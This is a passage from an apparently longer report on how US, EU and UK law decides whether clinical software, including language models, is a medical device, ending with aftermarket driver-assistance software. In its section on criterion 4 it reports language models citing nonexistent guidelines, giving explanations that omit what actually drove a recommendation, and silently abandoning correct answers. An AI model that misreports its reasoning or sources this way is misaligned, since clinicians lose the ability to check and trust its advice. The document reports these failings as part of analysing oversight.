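The statute uses the word "analyse" both to keep software in the device definition and to exclude it. FDLI's *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA's Regulation of Software* raised this problem soon after the law passed. Software that analyses a signal fails criterion 1, while software that analyses medical information meets criterion 2, so the outcome depends on what counts as medical information.

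In 2022, the FDA limited the term to information that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. Gonzalez and Newberger note that nobody knew exactly what that covered. Under the 2026 text, unusual information can also qualify if a clinician can understand it in context and if well-understood and accepted sources, such as clinical guidelines or peer-reviewed studies, support its relevance to the patient's care.

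Results from a certified device generally count as medical information too, provided the software uses them consistently with the device's labelling. For example, FDA might clear an ECG algorithm to flag patients who may need an ultrasound of the heart, and a separate summariser might treat that flag as a diagnosis of heart failure. The labelling does not support that use, so the summariser's maker could no longer assume that the flag counts as medical information.

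### A single recommendation

FDA made its largest change under criterion 3. In 2022 it held that software offering one specific answer, instead of a list of options, directed clinicians rather than supporting them. It took the same view of a risk score for a particular disease and a message that a patient "may exhibit signs" of one. It reasoned that clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information.

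FDA still says that a specific output or directive fails criterion 3. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and software that drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings with one suggested diagnosis for the radiologist to revise and finalise. FDA also deleted its statement about risk scores and included several scores among the examples.

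Covington points out that FDA does not explain how a developer should decide whether only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. Doctors often disagree about that, and a developer has an interest in concluding that its software's answer is the only appropriate one.

### Reviewing the basis

FDA recommends that the maker meet criterion 4 by explaining what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how the algorithm was developed and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or corrupted data for the individual patient. The maker can choose another approach if the clinician can still review the basis for the software's recommendation.

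The 2022 guidance called for a summary of the software's "logic or methods". FDA now accepts a summary of the general approach, at a level of detail that suits the user, and advises makers to put the facts most important to the decision first. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the change because the earlier recommendations seemed almost impossible to follow without revealing trade secrets.

FDA gives the example of software that reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and published summary results. FDA still considers it a device because clinicians cannot see which information the software took from the record, whether the validation data were independent of the development data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

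Software for urgent decisions also fails criterion 4. In 2022 FDA also counted urgency against software under criterion 3. The agency has since dropped urgency from its explanation of that criterion, but Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes that in some examples FDA still treats urgent software as failing both. The inconsistency makes little practical difference, because software that fails either criterion stays in the device definition.

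### Exemption and enforcement discretion

Non-device CDS is exempt by statute, so FDA cannot end the exemption by changing its policy. The health secretary can end it only through the formal process described in the opening section. The exemption does not cover software that meets the criteria for class III, the highest-risk class of device, or certain software used in making and transfusing blood products.

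Software under enforcement discretion, by contrast, is still a device, and FDA can withdraw the discretion, as Gonzalez and Newberger observe. They are puzzled that the agency did not simply reinterpret criterion 3. Cooley's article on the 2026 guidance says that software with a single recommendation "can be considered non-device CDS", but FDA's text does not state this.

FDA has changed its position on decision support software before. Its 2019 draft guidance included a category of software that would remain a device but receive enforcement discretion. The final 2022 guidance dropped that category, according to the National Law Review, so a company that had planned around the draft could no longer rely on it. FDA then made the January 2026 changes without a formal comment period. A hospital that buys software under the new policy should therefore ask whether the maker could meet the device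 rules if FDA withdrew the policy.

For a patient, the difference is small while the policy lasts. In either case, FDA neither reviews the software before sale nor expects the maker to follow the device rules on changes or incident reports. The cases differ in how easily the agency could close an oversight gap it found.

### A heart-risk score, one fact at a time

One of FDA's examples is software that estimates a patient's risk of cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack. It uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and level of BNP, a hormone the heart releases under strain.

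A blood pressure reading and a laboratory result are separate measurements, so the software meets criterion 1. Doctors accept all four inputs as relevant to heart disease, so it also meets criterion 2. It does not meet criterion 3 because it gives a doctor one specific result, and it is therefore a device. FDA nevertheless lists it among the products to which it will not apply the rules, but the maker still has to meet criterion 4 by giving the doctor enough information to review the estimate.

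Small changes reverse that result:

- If the software also uses genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation, FDA intends to regulate it.
- If it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, FDA also intends to regulate it, even if nothing else has changed.
- If it takes blood pressure from a continuous monitor, it analyses a pattern and fails criterion 1.
- If it gives the estimate to the patient and not to a clinician, this exemption is not available.

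FDA gives the first two changes itself, and the other two follow from its reading of the criteria.

Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA does not say how long the prediction period must be. In one example, FDA accepts estimates of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. In another, software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings is a device because FDA considers it time-critical, but the agency gives no prediction period. A developer with a 30-day heart-risk score therefore has to argue from examples on either side of the line between device and non-device software.

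The 24-hour limit has a sensible basis, since a doctor discussing a ten-year risk has time to look up the evidence, order another test or wait for the next appointment, while a patient who may have a heart attack tonight needs a decision now. But predicting risk over a longer period does not make the estimate more accurate, and a wrong long-term score can affect years of treatment.

### A model that reads only the report

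Many outside components read text already written by a certified device or by a clinician using it. FDA gives two examples of such text as medical information. One is an ECG report on which a clinician has noted atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. The other is a summary of the output of legally marketed image-analysis software, such as "twelve CAD annotations are present", which suggests that the text need not come from a person.

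A text report does not guarantee an exemption, however. The table applies FDA's examples to software that works with heart recordings and scans.

| What the software reads | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a Holter monitor report | Ranks treatment options | Not a device, if it meets the other criteria |
| Five heartbeat intervals from Holter data in the patient's record | Flags a possible irregular rhythm and recommends follow-up tests | Device: fails criteria 1, 2 and 3 |
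| An ECG waveform from a cleared device | Detects atrial fibrillation | Device: fails criteria 1, 2 and 3 |
| A radiologist's written findings | Drafts a summary with one suggested diagnosis | Device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| A radiologist's findings on a suspected stroke | Indicates whether to transfer the patient to a stroke centre | Device: fails criteria 3 and 4 |

The first two rows could come from the same recording of a patient. A model that receives the words "atrial fibrillation" may rank treatments without FDA review, but one that receives five numbers from which someone could infer an irregular rhythm is a device, even if it only recommends another test.

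The distinction exists because, when software starts from a written diagnosis, a clinician or a certified product has already interpreted the signal, and the doctor can read the same words as the model. Few doctors could check an algorithm's analysis of raw heartbeat intervals during an appointment. But the form of the data is a poor guide to how much harm an error can do. A model that omits the last three words of "possible atrial fibrillation, poor signal quality" could lead to an unnecessary prescription for a blood thinner.

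The form of the input can also change unintentionally. A hospital might connect a language model to a folder of PDF ECG reports, many of which include a picture of the trace. If the maker intends the model to read only the text, the software can stay outside the definition of a device. If the model can also interpret images and the maker promotes it for reading the trace, the same folder supplies a waveform. An investigator should therefore check both the files the model received and the maker's description of its inputs.

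The AI "consolidator" from the report's opening scenario, which would turn a heart patient's test results into a narrative, may or may not be a device, depending on what it does. FDA counts patient data summaries among the outputs that can meet criterion 3, so a narrative built from written reports could be exempt if the cardiologist can trace each statement to its source. The consolidator would be a device if it measured the ultrasound images itself or gave an emergency team instructions on what to do next. Covington notes that FDA has previously treated some documentation software as administrative support, which does not need to meet the four criteria, but that the line between administrative support and software that must meet them remains unclear.

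### Products with several functions

A maker may put exempt software and a device in the same product. Under section 520(o)(2), FDA may not regulate the exempt function as a device, but it may make the limited check of that function's effects described in the opening section. FDA's guidance on such products defines a function as a distinct purpose, so a product that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions.

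According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Multifunctional Devices* (2020), FDA asks whether the other function affects the safety or effectiveness of the function under review and, if so, whether the effect could increase risk or harm performance. For example, a summariser that shares a processor with an arrhythmia detector could delay the detector's alarms. The maker has to assess such effects and document the assessment.

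These questions concern the effect of the exempt function on the device. They are less suited to a summariser that misstates a correct result from the detector, because the detector still works as FDA reviewed it. A reviewer could argue that the misstatement makes the detector less effective in practice, but a maker could answer "no" to the first question and stop there. FDA also does not intend to review a function under enforcement discretion merely because it is part of a larger product.

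### Patients and wellness claims

Criterion 3 refers to a "health care professional", a term FDA takes to mean someone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide care. Software that gives medical recommendations to patients or their carers cannot use this exemption, however clearly it explains its recommendations. The exemption relies on a trained person who can judge the advice, and most patients lack that training. UpDoc, the insulin app in the previous section, went through clearance.

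Some of FDA's other policies for patient software offer enforcement discretion, but Covington found nothing new for symptom checkers or health chatbots in the January guidance. FDA's earlier drafts had proposed discretion for some consumer-facing decision support, but the 2022 and 2026 guidance both left it out.

Section 520(o)(1)(B) also excludes general wellness software from the device rules if it serves only to maintain or encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease, as Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains. An app that encourages people to walk more clearly qualifies. If the app promotes walking as a way to reduce the risk of a chronic disease, it falls under enforcement discretion instead of the exemption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*.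 In both cases, the product must be low-risk.

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) widened this policy on the day the agency first published the new CDS guidance. The agency had earlier sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a fitness wearable maker, because it considered estimating blood pressure "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Under the new policy, a non-invasive product may estimate blood pressure, oxygen or glucose if it does so only for wellness. The maker must not offer it as a substitute for an authorised device or have it guide medical treatment. The maker must also have validated any values the product shows that resemble clinical ones.

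Gonzalez and Newberger find the policy inconsistent about thresholds. It allows validated clinical values in one passage, but in another it bars notifications from using clinical thresholds or calling a reading abnormal. A notification may suggest seeing a professional without saying what is wrong, which they expect to confuse people.

Both policies can also apply in one patient's care. A wellness band may estimate blood pressure without FDA review, and a doctor may enter that estimate into a heart-risk score that FDA has not reviewed either. When FDA gives a blood pressure result as an example of medical information, the result comes from a "legally marketed device", and it is unclear from the CDS guidance whether a wellness estimate would also count. If it did, neither the measurement nor the calculation would have had an outside check.

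### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

ChatGPT Health, the product in the opening section that graded a columnist's heart, cannot qualify as non-device CDS because it gives its answers to consumers. OpenAI launched it in January 2026 to help people understand test results, prepare for appointments and explore wellness strategies, and says it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that this does not settle the matter. They point out that FDA can infer intended use from more than advertising, including a product's design, the circumstances of its distribution and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it. People will predictably ask the service about a cough or a mark on the skin. In their view, a maker that knows this and does not build in effective restrictions has designed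 a diagnostic product. They add that, unlike an ordinary medical website, the service bases its answers on the user's own records.

The part about evidence is persuasive, because if a disclaimer always decided whether software is a medical device, any maker could avoid device regulation by adding one. A regulator could test OpenAI's statement by uploading a record with an abnormal blood test, asking what is wrong, and seeing whether the service names a disease, recommends treatment or refuses to answer.

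A company can foresee a use without intending it. People type symptoms into search engines, and if FDA treated every failure to restrict medical use as proof of intent, many general-purpose products could become medical devices. The case for treating ChatGPT Health as a device is stronger than the case for a search engine because ChatGPT Health uses personal records. However, explaining a laboratory result and diagnosing the patient are different functions, and FDA can regulate one without regulating the other. A finding that the diagnostic function is a device would therefore not bring appointment preparation under the device rules.

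Martin and Peile also conclude that FDA should be obliged to act. That does not follow from their reading of the device definition, because the agency can use enforcement discretion for products the definition covers. Even if ChatGPT Health is a device, whether FDA should make it meet the device rules depends on how much harm it does and what people would use instead.

OpenAI could argue that some of the service falls under the wellness policy. The policy easily covers a suggestion to walk more, but not an explanation of an abnormal test result. The F grade for heart health is also hard to describe as encouraging a healthy lifestyle, because FDA does not let a wellness notification call a reading abnormal.

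### The case for the looser policy

Under the 2022 guidance, software that named only one drug for a patient was a device, even if a clinical guideline recommended only that drug. This gave makers an incentive to try to avoid regulation by listing inferior alternatives. Covington says this made it hard to follow both FDA's policy and good clinical practice. The statute does not exclude risk scores by name.

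Cooley adds that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only one paper, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. The paper's age does not make the concern wrong, but FDA could have relied on evidence from medicine. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* describes more flexibility in certain areas but no wholesale revision, so the change is smaller than some headlines suggested.

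Gonzalez and Newberger support much of the policy and think the FDA has sometimes been too conservative about low-risk software. But they ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of safety, because risk scores and likely diagnoses can harm patients if nobody has validated them properly.

Suppose a clinic offers preventive treatment to patients whose ten-year risk of a heart attack is above 10 per cent. It buys a risk score that works well for the population on which the maker developed it but reports half the true risk for the clinic's own patients. A patient whose true risk is 16 per cent gets a score of 8 per cent and is not offered treatment. The doctor can confirm that the patient's weight, smoking history and test results are correct and still have no reason to doubt the score. Finding the error would require data on how many similar patients went on to have heart attacks.

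FDA recommends that makers describe their clinical studies and the patients in them, so a careful hospital could spot the problem. But FDA does not check the description before sale, and a small clinic may have nobody who can judge it. The looser policy is easier to defend for a published score that researchers have tested in many populations than for a new score supported only by its maker's evidence. FDA partly accounts for this difference by insisting on accepted sources, but a score can still combine familiar inputs badly.

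### Whether a language model's reasons can satisfy criterion 4

The 2026 guidance mentions "AI/ML techniques" once, as a method that a maker might summarise for clinicians, although some lawyers have called the guidance silent on AI. FDA evidently does not think that machine learning rules out an exemption, but the guidance does not explain how a language model could qualify.

In *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, Shiyi Xu (2026) of Capital Medical University in Beijing argues that language models fail the criterion if one takes it seriously. Xu gives three reasons. First, the basis for a model's answer is a calculation of probabilities that no clinician can inspect, and the explanation it writes afterwards is just more output. Second, a model may cite documents that don't exist or don't support its claim. Third, a single confident recommendation hides how uncertain the model was.

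Xu illustrates the problem with a hypothetical 82-year-old patient who weighs 58 kilograms and has a creatinine level, a measure of kidney function, of 1.7 milligrams per decilitre. A model recommends 5 milligrams of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day and cites guideline text that does not exist. The drug's prescribing information calls for 2.5 milligrams if a patient meets at least two of three conditions, and this patient meets all three: age 80 or more, weight 60 kilograms or less, and creatinine 1.5 or more. A busy doctor accepts the model's explanation, and the patient has a severe haemorrhage.

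The example supports Xu's concern about false citations, but it also shows a way to meet the criterion. If ordinary code rather than the model had copied the dosing rule from the official label and placed it beside the patient's three values, the doctor could have found the mistake in seconds without knowing how the model reached its answer. FDA's guidance supports this reading of "basis", since the agency asks for the inputs, the sources and how the logic applies to the patient, but not for a record of every internal calculation. Clinicians can likewise check the evidence a colleague gives them without being able to inspect the colleague's thinking directly.

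Xu's argument is stronger against recommendations with no short rule behind them. A model might read 200 pages of notes and suggest a rare disease because of a combination of small details. Its explanation may mention three of them when others led to the suggestion. In the previous section's imaging experiments, models that abandoned a right answer after seeing a false finding almost never mentioned the conflict. A clinician who relied on such an explanation would not know what had influenced the recommendation. FDA gives this as one of its reasons for treating the mammogram software as a device.

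FDA recommends showing missing data and other unknowns, but the model's conclusion can be uncertain even when the record is complete. A doctor can use validation results to see how often the software is wrong on average. Those results are less informative if the model gives different answers to the same question, or if the maker has replaced the model since the validation study.

A language model may be able to meet criterion 4, but its own explanation of a recommendation is not enough. A hospital can test a product by hiding that explanation and asking clinicians to check the recommendation against the patient's data and the original sources on the screen. If they can't do this within a normal appointment, the maker's claim to the exemption is weak.

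## Deciding whether clinical software is a medical device in Europe and the United Kingdom

Under the European Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. This applies even if a clinician can review the reasons for the software's recommendations, because European law has no equivalent of the American exemption for such software.

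Makers usually work through the definition with the *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), known as MDCG 2019-11. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states, issued the guidance and revised it in June 2025. It is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation.

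### The European test in order

The first step of the test is to check whether the software is an accessory or operates a hardware device. Device law covers both kinds, even if the software has no medical purpose of its own, and software that operates a device falls in that device's risk class or a higher one. An AI agent whose maker intends it to change a ventilator's settings would therefore come under device law at this step. For other software, three questions remain.

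1. Does it do more than store, transmit or look up data? An archive that returns every report from May does not. A language model that writes a new summary of those reports does.
2. Does it serve individual patients? A medical atlas or a generic treatment pathway does not, and neither does a program that only counts cases across a population.
3. Does it have a medical intended purpose? Invoicing and staff planning do not count, but recommending treatment from a patient's own data does.

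This test does not depend on how dangerous the software is. A booking program could cause a patient's death by losing an urgent cancer referral and still not be a medical device, so anyone looking for oversight gaps needs to look beyond the device definition.

The leading judgment is *Snitem and Philips France* (C-329/16), which the Court of Justice gave in December 2017 under an older directive. France required makers of prescription software to obtain a national certificate. Philips and the trade association Snitem objected because Philips's program already carried the CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU law. The program could check a prescription against the patient's data for contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The court held that software with such a function is a medical device even if it doesn't act directly on the body. It also held that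 only the modules of a program that meet the definition need the mark. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, read the judgment as confirming that intended purpose still decides whether software is a medical device.

Tools that only organise information are harder to classify. Blatti (2025), in *When Are LLMs for Clinical Documentation Considered Medical Devices*, argues that speech-recognition and summarisation tools can be devices even though they leave the final diagnosis to the doctor. Most earlier scholars leaned towards the opposite view. Blatti's position is easier to accept for a summariser that selects what a cardiologist will see than for a dictation tool that writes down what the cardiologist says. On Blatti's view, the "consolidator" from the opening section would probably be a device in Europe if its maker offered it to help cardiologists reach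 a diagnosis, even if it worked only from written reports.

### Rule 11 and the risk classes

A device's class determines who checks it before sale. Makers of most class I devices declare conformity themselves, while a notified body must assess software in classes IIa, IIb and III. Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

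Read literally, the rule would put a lot of software in class III, because a wrong decision about cancer can kill. MDCG softens this by also considering how much the software contributes to the decision.

| Patient's condition | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
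| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

For example, software that diagnoses an acute stroke from images is in class III. Software that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor is in class IIa even though the disease is critical, because it only informs the choice. The table is illustrative, and a notified body may disagree with a maker about whether a recommendation informs or drives a decision. Very little software that advises on diagnosis or treatment can stay in class I.

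### Drawing the line between modules

A maker may certify only part of a program. If a hospital platform stores records, sends invoices and calculates chemotherapy doses, only the dose calculator needs certification. The maker sets the boundary of the device, but must tell users which modules carry the CE mark and explain how the modules depend on each other. If a device module works with other modules or equipment, the maker must also show that the whole combination, including the connection, is safe and does not impair the device's performance.

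The 2025 revision extends this work to screens that are not medical devices. For example, a certified program that detects lung nodules might show its results through a general records platform that cuts long messages short. The radiologist would see "9 mm nodule, right upper lobe" but not "low confidence, image blurred". The program's maker now has to include the platform's interface in its usability and clinical performance evaluations, even though device law does not cover the platform.

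A poster in the forum thread *Clarification on MDCG 2019-11 revision June 2025* says some makers certified only a back-end algorithm and sold it to other companies, which added their own input and display screens without any assessment. The poster names no products, so the account does not show how common the practice was. Under the June 2025 revision, the algorithm's maker would have to evaluate those screens, or at least specify what a customer's screen must show and test that specification.

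The published guidance calls for assessing the device software "including relevant non-medical functionalities". A draft that MDCG discussed in May 2025 had called for assessing the entire software system, so the final wording gives makers more room to argue that a function is not relevant. The guidance also shares a weakness with FDA's policy on multiple functions, since a maker cannot evaluate software that a hospital adds later. Article 16 of the regulation helps in some of these cases, because a company takes on the maker's duties if it changes a certified device's intended purpose, for instance by offering children's hospitals a nodule detector intended for adults.

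### From device class to the AI Act

Device status also affects which duties apply under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Under Article 6(1), AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. Its maker then has further duties on training data, logging, human oversight and monitoring after sale, and can show compliance with them in the same assessment as its device duties. But the AI Act does not change a product's device class, as OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains.

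A second route covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing emergency calls. Blatti notes that healthcare AI outside both routes is not high-risk. If a summariser falls outside the device definition, its maker will therefore usually avoid the high-risk duties too, and so has two reasons to describe the product as administrative.

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that do not materially influence decisions. The system must do at least one of four things:

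- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews the change
- prepare for an assessment that falls under Annex III

A program that puts emergency call notes into a standard format might qualify for the exemption. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and profiling includes automatically evaluating a person's health, so a program that ranks callers by how ill they seem would not qualify.

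The exemption also does not apply to the device route, so a maker whose AI is in class IIa cannot avoid high-risk status by calling its output preparatory, however much the doctor edits it afterwards.

Many of these products rely on a language model from another company. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that gives a general-purpose model a medical purpose, and so creates a high-risk system, takes on the provider's duties for that system. Khan and Saeed warn that this company may be unable to make the model's developer hand over the necessary documents, especially if the developer is outside the EU. They recommend making access to the documents a condition of purchase. They would also require a new conformity assessment if the developer retrains the model in a way that alters the clinical performance on record, but the Act leaves the exact threshold unsettled.

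### What had become law by December 2026

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It delayed the Annex III duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The duties for AI in products such as medical devices were delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Commission may also limit particular AI Act requirements for these products if sector law already provides equivalent protection. Until the new dates, a high-risk device still has to meet device law but not the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

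The device regulation had not changed by 5 December 2026. On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform that would relax the classification rules for certain devices and end fixed five-year recertification (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). It would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act's product list where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position in early December 2026 and kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament was due to vote later that month. Until a reform passes, makers have to classify software under the existing Rule 11.

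### One imaging tool under three sets of rules

Suppose a certified CT system reports a 9-millimetre nodule in a patient's lung. A separate language model reads that report and the patient's history, then drafts "repeat CT in three months" for a radiologist to edit.

The tool does not operate the scanner, so its status under the European test depends on the three questions. It is a device because it creates new information for an individual patient to guide diagnosis and follow-up. If it only informs the radiologist's choice, it belongs in class IIa by analogy with the chemotherapy example. If its maker intends it to determine the next step for a possible cancer, class IIb is more likely. Both classes require assessment by a notified body, so the tool is also high-risk under the AI Act.

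Great Britain still applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow directives that the EU has since replaced, while Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), publishes a flow chart for software and wrote an early version of it for the older framework (MHRA, 2016). The British test also depends on the maker's intended purpose. The agency usually treats decision support as a device if it applies automated reasoning to a patient's data, so the drafting tool would be a device in Britain too.

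Its class would probably be lower, though. The 2002 Regulations have no Rule 11, and their rule for diagnostic devices puts software in class IIa mainly when it allows a direct diagnosis. A tool that drafts a follow-up plan from another system's finding would probably be in class I, so its maker could declare conformity without outside review. The government announced in 2022 that it would adopt stricter classes for software, so a maker would need to check which rules are in force at the time of sale.

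| What the tool does with the finding | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files it unchanged | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
| Lists follow-up options and their basis for the radiologist | Not a device, if it meets the four criteria | Device, probably class IIa | Device, probably class I |
| Drafts one recommendation | Device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is appropriate and the other criteria are met | Device, class IIa or IIb | Device, probably class I |

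American law differs because Congress treated the clinician's review as a safeguard and excluded software from the definition of a device if a clinician can review its advice. European lawmakers kept such software in the definition and set the level of scrutiny by device class. The form of the input also matters less in Europe. Software that ranks treatments from a written diagnosis of atrial fibrillation is a device there, as is software that looks for an irregular rhythm in heartbeat intervals. The European test is the same whether the user is a doctor or a patient.

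Under the European approach, the hospital gets an independent check of the software, and the maker must report serious incidents. But a small company also has to pay for a notified body's review of a tool that may only repeat a well-known guideline, and some companies will not bring such a tool to Europe.

### Language models and scribes in the United Kingdom

In March 2023, the MHRA said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model developed, adapted or promoted for a medical purpose is likely to be one. The agency applies its ordinary test, so a hospital cannot tell whether a product is a medical device from the name of the model inside it.

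AI scribes produce clinical notes from the audio of a consultation. In guidance issued in April 2025, NHS England said that a product that only transcribes speech is unlikely to be a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the conversation is likely to be one. It told NHS organisations that summarising products need at least class I status. The distinction makes sense because a summary can leave out a symptom such as chest pain and still read as if it were complete, whereas a doctor can check a transcript against what the patient said.

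The manufacturer of a Class I device is legally required to keep technical documentation and report serious incidents, but Class I status does not mean an outside body has tested the summaries. An NHS hospital therefore still needs its own evidence of how often the product omits or invents a symptom. The MHRA has been preparing wider device reforms since it published its 2023 position, so buyers should check for newer guidance.

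### Intended purpose and actual use

Khan and Saeed argue that a test based only on the maker's description does not account for how software affects decisions. Because of automation bias, a risk score can shape a decision even if its maker calls it "advisory". They would also consider the software's actual capacity to influence decisions, but only if it uses data about an individual patient and its influence is reasonably foreseeable in the setting its maker intends. Under this test, a tool that moves suspected cancers to the top of a radiologist's list could be a device, whatever its label, but a dashboard of the department's total workload could not.

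The obvious reply is that makers would have to answer for conduct they do not control. A company might sell a summariser for insurance letters, which a hospital then uses to decide which patients need urgent scans. The company has no clinical evidence for that use, may not know about it and cannot supervise the staff. Foreseeability does not fully solve the problem because, as in the dispute over ChatGPT Health, a broad reading of it could turn most general-purpose chatbots into medical devices. Their developers would then have to prove them safe for countless medical uses or block those uses.

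The wording of the regulation also favours the makers. It defines intended purpose by what the maker states on the label and in the instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation, so a court would have to stretch the text to include use that the maker never mentioned. The FDA, by contrast, can look beyond the maker's statements when it infers intent. Once a product counts as a device in Europe, the maker must include foreseeable misuse in the risk assessment. Such misuse also matters in EU product liability law, but only after someone has suffered harm.

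A maker's claim that it did not intend a particular use is much weaker when it built that use into the product. Promotional statements already count towards intended purpose, so a disclaimer in the instructions does not cancel an advertisement that promises fewer missed cancers. Design is also good evidence of intent, even where the law gives it less weight. If a "documentation" tool comes with a field headed "likely diagnosis", its maker chose to have it produce diagnoses. If a hospital added that field to a plain summariser, the choice was the hospital's, and the hospital should test what appears there.

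## Deciding who answers for driver-assistance software added after sale

A maker of medical software can often stay outside device law by choosing how to describe its product's purpose. US vehicle law leaves less room for this because it covers almost any part or accessory made for a car. But it requires little testing before sale, and its ban on disabling safety equipment does not apply to owners who do the work themselves.

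The best-known product of this kind is openpilot, free driver-assistance software from the US company comma.ai. It is a Level 2 system, so it steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise at all times. It is also aftermarket, meaning someone other than the car's maker adds it after the first sale. In July 2026, comma's *Supported Cars* list had 332 entries.

### How openpilot controls a car

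The computers in a modern car exchange messages over an internal network, the CAN bus. In a car with lane keeping, a factory camera unit typically sends steering requests over this network to the power steering. To install openpilot, an owner sticks a device with its own cameras to the windscreen and connects it to the car with a harness made for that model. According to the documentation for *opendbc*, the project's car-interface code, the harness splits one of the car's networks so that openpilot can send its own commands in place of the factory system's.

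The device reads speed and steering angle from the car's network, works out a path from its camera images and calculates steering and speed commands. A separate safety program on a small processor called the panda blocks commands outside fixed limits. The rest go to the car's existing controllers in the format the factory system would have used.

On some cars openpilot only steers. In a 2017 to 2022 Honda CR-V it can also control speed, but in a 2023 to 2026 CR-V Honda's own cruise control does. If the newer car fails to slow for a stopped lorry, the fault could be Honda's. An investigator has to find out which system was controlling the speed before deciding who is responsible for the failure.

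### Limits on steering, braking and inattention

In its *Safety* document, comma sets two main requirements. The driver must be able to retake control at once by pressing the brake pedal or a cancel button, and the car must not change course too quickly for the driver to react. At the steering limit, openpilot takes 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre US highway lane has 0.95 metres on each side, so a completely wrong command could bring it to the lane line in a little under 0.9 seconds. A driver with both hands on the wheel might correct that in time, but one who first has to look up probably would not.

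The software also limits how hard it can brake. This reduces the risk of a rear-end crash if it brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, but it lengthens the stopping distance. With the limit of 3.5 metres per second squared that comma used in 2018, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) needs about 129 metres to stop. A driver who brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 56 metres after pressing the pedal.

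Both limits protect against wrong commands, but not against missing ones. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma tells developers that at Level 2 "doing nothing is always a safe option", because the driver must never rely on the car to act. That is reasonable on a clear road, but when the car is approaching a stationary lorry, doing nothing leads to a crash unless the driver brakes. The company warns in *Limitations* that openpilot may not steer around stopped vehicles and that its cruise control may not work properly when one is in the lane.

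A camera that watches the driver is meant to compensate for this weakness. It triggers escalating warnings, and openpilot may become unavailable for a while if the driver ignores them. But comma acknowledges that the monitor can fail in the dark or in bright light and cannot always detect a tired or inattentive driver.

### What the car maker never tested

Honda or Toyota will have tested its own camera, software and steering together, but it did not test the steering with openpilot's commands, or the rest of the car with part of its network diverted. openpilot's developers respond that it uses only commands designed for driver assistance, so the limits built into the steering still apply. Those limits protect well against a violent swerve, but less well against a mild command at the wrong moment. For example, a factory system might stop steering when its camera loses the lane markings, while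 openpilot keeps steering. The car maker would have had no reason to test the steering in that situation.

Adding driver-assistance software can also disable a safety feature the car already had. In an older version of its instructions, which the GitHub user habiana copied in *openpilot*, the openpilot project warned that disconnecting a factory control unit on some Toyotas would disable automatic emergency braking. An owner could get smoother steering but lose the feature most likely to help with a stopped car. The opendbc developers list their own emergency braking among their longer-term goals.

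The project tests each release on simulated inputs, on its devices and in cars, and its automated tests execute every line of the safety code. Executing every line doesn't show that the tests include every situation a car will meet. Volunteers write most of the support for new car models, and comma does the final safety and quality checks.

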